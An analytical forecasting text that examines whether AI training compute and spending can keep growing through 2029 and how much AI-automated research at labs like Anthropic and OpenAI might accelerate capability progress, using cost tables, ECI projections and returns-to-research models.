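### What happens if spending stops growing

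The 2025 forum analysis *Slowdown After 2028* works out when developers will run out of money to maintain the trend:

| Year | Training system | Cost | Possible training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | no estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | same trend continued | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

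The computing power of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year, while their cost grew 2.35-fold. At that rate, one system would cost $770 billion by 2030, which according to the essay is impossible without a transformative commercial success. If spending then levelled off, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years, until about 2050.

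The essay also predicts a data shortage. It argues that very sparse models might need 240 training tokens per active parameter, 12 times the Chinchilla ratio, in which case a 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run would need 1,400 trillion tokens. This argument is weaker than the essay's financial arithmetic because its supporting evidence comes from much smaller models, and because the study of mixture-of-experts scaling described earlier found that sparse models' extra need for data shrank as compute grew.

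One commenter on the essay argues that chipmakers would cut prices if spending stopped growing. According to the reply, removing the avoidable profit would reduce the cost of a system by at most about 60%, which would save less than three of the 22 years. Lower margins would be a one-time gain, so they can't change the long-run rate.

Another commenter points out that progress lags behind compute because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter would expect no obvious slowdown in progress until around 2031 or 2032. Even if developers stopped adding chips and staff, the commenter's rough guess is that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. This informed guess suggests that annual forecasts like those in the worked example will show a slowdown too early.

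Toby Ord expects the slowdown sooner. In a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted appreciable slowing from 2027. This fits his argument that cheap growth in reinforcement learning would run out, which could happen even if investment stays strong. Because he predicted slowing only from 2027, the steady pace of 2026 is only weak evidence against his forecast.

### Checking the premises against 2026

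Capability has stayed on trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still puts the ECI's growth at 14 points a year, even though the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was still Grok 4's. The public evidence is therefore hard to reconcile with a case for continued growth that relies on ever-larger training runs, but not with one that relies on developers' total compute.

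The stall in the size of training runs is also a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' model. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β, which implies that if final runs stopped growing while experiments kept growing at the old rate, horizon growth should fall to about half its previous rate (0.95 ÷ 1.95). But progress on the ECI didn't slow. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them, and reinforcement learning may have made experiments more valuable. Either way, their model doesn't account for a change in how developers use compute.

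Horizons have also grown faster than the model assumes. It uses a constant doubling time of about seven months, but METR estimates that the doubling time since 2024 is closer to three months, and compute growth hasn't accelerated to match. Even on the seven-month trend, a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would reach a month of work, about 170 hours, in spring 2028, which is earlier than the 2029 date that Whitfill and colleagues got by extending the trend. We shouldn't take their dates literally, but their warning about the direction of change may still be right, because a burst of progress from reasoning models doesn't show what would happen if compute growth slowed.

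Developers have more hardware than *Slowdown After 2028* projected. The essay projected a 2026 training system equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre, Colossus 2, had reached 1.5 million by November. Epoch AI's figure for the largest data centre in August 2024 is 80,000.

Known plans for the next record-holder suggest slower growth. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which implies growth of about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2, compared with about 3.3-fold a year recently. A larger site could still appear by then, but this would be difficult because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. At the essay's 2025 prices, Hyperion would cost about $80 billion, well below the $140 billion system on the essay's path for 2028.

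Chips have also been getting cheaper faster than the essay assumed. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate, the 2,000-fold increase with flat spending would take 19 years instead of 22. Most of the gain came in one jump, when buyers switched to Blackwell chips, so the 49% rate may not last. This rate also helps explain why the world's new computing capacity has kept growing 2.5-fold a year while capital spending grew by about 70% a year, since 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5.

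The premise that funding will keep growing looks stronger than it did in 2025. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than the threefold a year given in *AI in 2030*, and Epoch AI finds that compute spending is rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers are planning projects far beyond their current profits and possibly beyond what they can raise themselves. These developers depend on cloud companies and investors, who could withdraw their support well before any physical limit applies.

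OpenAI's plans imply a mild slowdown. Epoch AI calculates that if "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 means 12, OpenAI's capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold. Chips deliver about 40% more computation per watt each year, so annual growth in computing power would fall from about 4.2-fold to 3.5-fold. Replacing fourfold with 3.5-fold in the worked forecast lowers it by only about a point a year.

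The evidence from 2026 favours continued growth for the next year or two, because the necessary data centres are already running or under construction. It is much less informative about 2029, because the case for a slowdown depends mostly on what happens once spending can no longer multiply, which no data from 2026 can test.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to extend every trend at once without checking that the results fit together. *AI in 2030* projects that frontier training compute will grow 4- to 5-fold a year and installed chip capacity 2.3-fold, and it notes that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity. If both trends continued for five years, with training compute growing 4.5-fold, one run would need

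2.5% × (4.5 ÷ 2.3)⁵ ≈ 72%

of all the AI chips in the world. Longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic would reduce this share, and the chip stock has recently grown faster than 2.3-fold. But no developer could get anything like 72%, so at least one of the trends has to change.

Forecasters also treat one-time gains as yearly ones. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit that developers will probably reach around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, training compute that was growing fivefold a year will grow only 3.6-fold. In the worked forecast with threefold software progress, this slowdown reduces the predicted gain by about 2 ECI points a year.

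Forecasters can make the same mistake with systems engineering. The 2.1-fold gain in the earlier example happens once and adds about 4 points to a five-year forecast. Counting it every year would add 21.

Finally, people often mistake slower growth for a halt. If progress fell from 14 points a year to 8, the slowdown would be severe, but the best model would still improve by 16 points in two years, the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. At roughly five points per doubling, time horizons would triple every year.

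### An estimate to 2029

A forecast for the next three years can use the last section's central estimate of sixfold software progress a year, half of which depends on compute. Given the past gain of 14 points a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute is then worth about 10 points. A reasonable assumption is that compute grows 3.5-fold in the first year, the rate in OpenAI's plans, and 2.5-fold in the second, the current growth rate of the world's new chip capacity. Growth then slows to twofold in the third year as spending becomes harder to increase.

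| Year to September | Compute growth | ECI points gained | Forecast ECI | ECI if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.5× | 13 | 179 | 180 |
| 2028 | 2.5× | 11 | 190 | 194 |
| 2029 | 2× | 9 | 199 | 208 |

The forecast is a point below the trend in 2027, too little to detect, and about eight months behind it by 2029. If progress trails compute by a year or more, the gap in 2029 will be smaller and more of the slowdown will come later.

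An 80% range for September 2029 might run from 187 to 215, not counting any speedup from AI systems doing the research. The model of Whitfill and colleagues would give the low end if compute growth halved immediately. Reaching the high end would require gains of more than 16 points a year, so developers would probably need another advance as large as reasoning models.

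## Deciding how much AI-run research changes the forecast

The forecast to 2029 left out any speedup from AI systems doing more of the research themselves. Developers already use these systems to write training code, set up and monitor experiments, clean training text and build reinforcement-learning tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company's researchers used coding agents mainly for research and infrastructure code. By August they used agents more for every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output.

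These improvements already count towards utilization or software progress, so AI-run research shouldn't get a factor of its own. Instead, it changes how fast the existing factors grow.

### When progress can feed itself

The returns to software research, written r, measure how much a given amount of research improves efficiency. Doubling cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

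Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency lets them do twice as much research per month. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 0.7, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or 2.69, for efficiency to double, so each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research as the one before. The systems do that research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.35 times as long. If r is 1.3, the factor is only 1.70, and each doubling takes 0.85 times as long as the last.

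In this table, the first doubling takes six months:

| Efficiency reached | Months for this doubling, r = 0.7 | Total months, r = 0.7 | Months for this doubling, r = 1.3 | Total months, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 4× | 8.1 | 14 | 5.1 | 11 |
| 8× | 10.9 | 25 | 4.4 | 15 |
| 16× | 14.6 | 40 | 3.7 | 19 |
| 32× | 19.7 | 59 | 3.2 | 22 |

When r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing unless people or chips are added, and when r is above 1, it speeds up even without more of either. At r = 1.3, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 41 months, which means that some limit missing from the formula would slow progress before then.

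Epoch AI finds that published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. If growth has been steady, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. With the sixfold software progress in the baseline forecast, r would be ln 6 ÷ ln 3, or about 1.6, and progress would be self-sustaining. But this calculation attributes all of the gain to research, including any part that came from bigger training runs.

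### Experiments need chips

A thousand automated researchers can't test a thousand ideas if they have enough chips for only ten experiments. Experiments already took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The experiments often have to be large, too. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

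A simple formula for research in which labour and compute substitute poorly is

research effort = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E)

L is research labour, human and AI together, and E is the compute for experiments, both relative to today. The table holds E at 1 and compares this formula with √(L × E), in which labour replaces compute more easily:

| Research labour | Research effort, poor substitution | Research effort, easier substitution |
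|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2× | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100× | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1,000× | 2.0 | 32 |

If labour is a poor substitute for compute, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. The choice between the two formulas matters a great deal, but nobody knows which is more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

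The usual reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They might choose more promising ideas, stop failing runs earlier, or learn from small runs what others need large runs to learn. If they got twice as much from each experiment, E would in effect double. Under the first formula, ten times the labour would then give 3.3 times the research effort instead of 1.8 times, and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. If every new model improved the choice of experiments again, the ceiling would keep rising.

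There is a little evidence that AI is getting better at making research decisions. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its own researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The comparison doesn't measure how much compute the better decisions would save. Good judgement also can't remove the limits of small experiments. Epoch AI notes, for example, that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

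Scale-dependent improvements strengthen the objection, because developers need larger training runs to get the full benefit of a new method, even if finding it cost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising only A to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, while raising both to 1,000 increases it to 1,000,000.

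The real effect is milder but still large. By Forethought's figures, the same discoveries would have brought only about half of the efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, if compute hadn't grown. Counting only that half in the calculation above lowers r from 1.6 to 0.8, so progress would no longer be self-sustaining.

This doesn't settle the matter, because growing compute may have led researchers to methods that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems with a fixed number of chips might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic labs do. Anson Ho of Epoch AI adds that gains from better data, such as new reinforcement-learning tasks, may depend less on scale. But he thought a self-feeding acceleration less likely after looking into scale dependence than he had before.

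The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may also be limited. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that growth models usually ignore how hard it is to divide research into parts and recombine the results. Even a million copies of an AI model can't run an experiment that depends on this month's results until they have those results.

### What Anthropic measured

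Anthropic published an index of AI involvement in its own research in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale designed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

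Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then studied how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings.

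The rise is too large to be only a quirk of the ratings, but the index doesn't measure speed. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, while all other work goes at its old pace. Research would then be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true figure could be lower because supervision takes time, or higher because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

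Anthropic gave a more direct estimate in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic also had far fewer chips a year earlier, so AI assistance can't account for the whole difference.

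### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. In the previous six months, researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

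By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Willison (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that the figure was about $50 in April and $150 in June, and guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI fitted a trend to this spending and found it doubling roughly every month. Another year of monthly doublings would bring it to about $2.5 million per researcher per day, so the trend can't last.

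Agents also use chips that could have run experiments, and the dollar figure for spending doesn't reflect that loss. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

In total, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. If agents were as productive per hour as researchers, which is doubtful, total labour would be 4.1 times the human labour alone. Even then, under the poor-substitution formula, research effort would be only 1.6 times as high. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures. It reports a record number of experiments per researcher but notes that its compute supply also grew.

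### More code and faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If half of research time went to coding and coding became eight times as fast, research as a whole would be only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would still take as long as before. The extra lines may also be worth less than the earlier ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic because people couldn't check code as fast as Claude wrote it.

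Self-reported speedups are even harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff and gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers, but an influential study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI slowed them down. When METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

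Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. That is true, but the companies choose which figures to release. Epoch AI's spending trend only partly avoids this problem, because Epoch's analysis is independent but its data come from OpenAI.

Results from independent tests are less impressive. No model passed Epoch AI's trial with its own work. METR also measured how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents were cheaper at first, but they soon ran out of easy improvements, and their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve came from a single run, so another could easily flatten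 at a different point.

The ECI was still rising by 14 points a year in November 2026. AI may have helped to keep progress steady, for example as new ideas got harder to find. But if research had become several times faster overall, we should expect the ECI to be rising at least somewhat faster by now.

### How far the feedback is from sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their formal model, since some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for full automation. They ask instead when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is

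r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per gain in efficiency) > 1

They set r to 1 and estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points. Research effort would therefore have to rise by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for each point. The baseline forecast uses a higher r of 1.6 but only about 4.4 points per 2.7-fold gain. These differences nearly cancel, so its threshold is 14%.

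For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI gave no help then and made research four times as fast by the time of Opus 4.8, each point corresponds to a compounding increase of about 9% in research speed. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. If the gain was less than twofold, as Anthropic's August report implies, each point corresponds to an increase of at most about 4%.

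These averages could hide a recent change. If the first 8 of the 16 points had no effect and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those last points was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. If the gain was only twofold, each was worth 9%, which is still below it. The feedback is therefore probably too weak to sustain itself now, but it is strengthening, and the calculation is too rough to show how close it is to the threshold. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

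The condition also leaves out funding. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* shows that faster research and higher output that pays for more research can together make growth explosive. For the next three years, the baseline already includes most of the effect of this extra funding, because it assumes that revenue and investors will keep paying for more chips.

### Adjusting the forecast

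The baseline's sixfold software progress is estimated from recent data, so it already includes whatever AI contributed up to September 2026. Only AI help beyond that should raise the forecast.

Suppose AI provides 1.2 times as much research labour as the trend would have in the first year, 1.7 times in the second and 2.5 times in the third, while experiments get the chips already in the forecast. The poor-substitution formula converts this into the extra research effort below. Software contributes about 7.5, 6.5 and 6 ECI points in the three baseline years, and the table assumes that it speeds up in proportion to effort:

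| Year to September | Research labour | Research effort | ECI points added | Baseline ECI | Adjusted ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.2× | 1.09× | 0.7 | 179 | 180 |
| 2028 | 1.7× | 1.26× | 1.7 | 190 | 192 |
| 2029 | 2.5× | 1.43× | 2.5 | 199 | 204 |

The labour figures are guesses, but even much larger ones would have a fairly modest effect. Under this formula, unlimited research labour from the first day would add 20 points by 2029. A much bigger effect would require AI to make experiments more productive or to replace them, and the upper end of the range should include that possibility.

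In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert put the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. If growth tripled only in the last of the three years, that year would add 27 points instead of 9, and the baseline would end at 217. The top of the 80% range for September 2029 should therefore rise from 215 to about 225. The bottom stays at 187, because AI assistance may do little more than offset a shortage of chips.

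Predictions of full automation are a poor guide to how much to adjust the forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor. Such a system could still take as long as people would if both had to wait for the same experiments.

A larger adjustment would be justified if a new model greatly increased research output with the same staff and chips. At 15% per point, a model that scored five points higher than its predecessor would have to double that output. A developer could test this by randomly assigning teams the new model or the old one, giving them equal compute for experiments, and checking which of their improvements still worked in a large training run. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators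 access comparable to that of its own staff, so outsiders may soon be able to verify such a result.

The gain would also have to recur over several generations of models. Cunningham and colleagues warn of growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of training until little is left to improve. For example, if low-level code already runs at 50% of its maximum speed, AI could at most double that speed.

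Without an experiment like this, the best public signal would be a rise of 20 or more ECI points in a year when compute grew no more than 3.5-fold. That rise would require about 27-fold software progress instead of sixfold. A new method could cause such a jump without help from AI, as reasoning models did in 2024, so the forecaster would also want evidence that AI systems had found the improvements.
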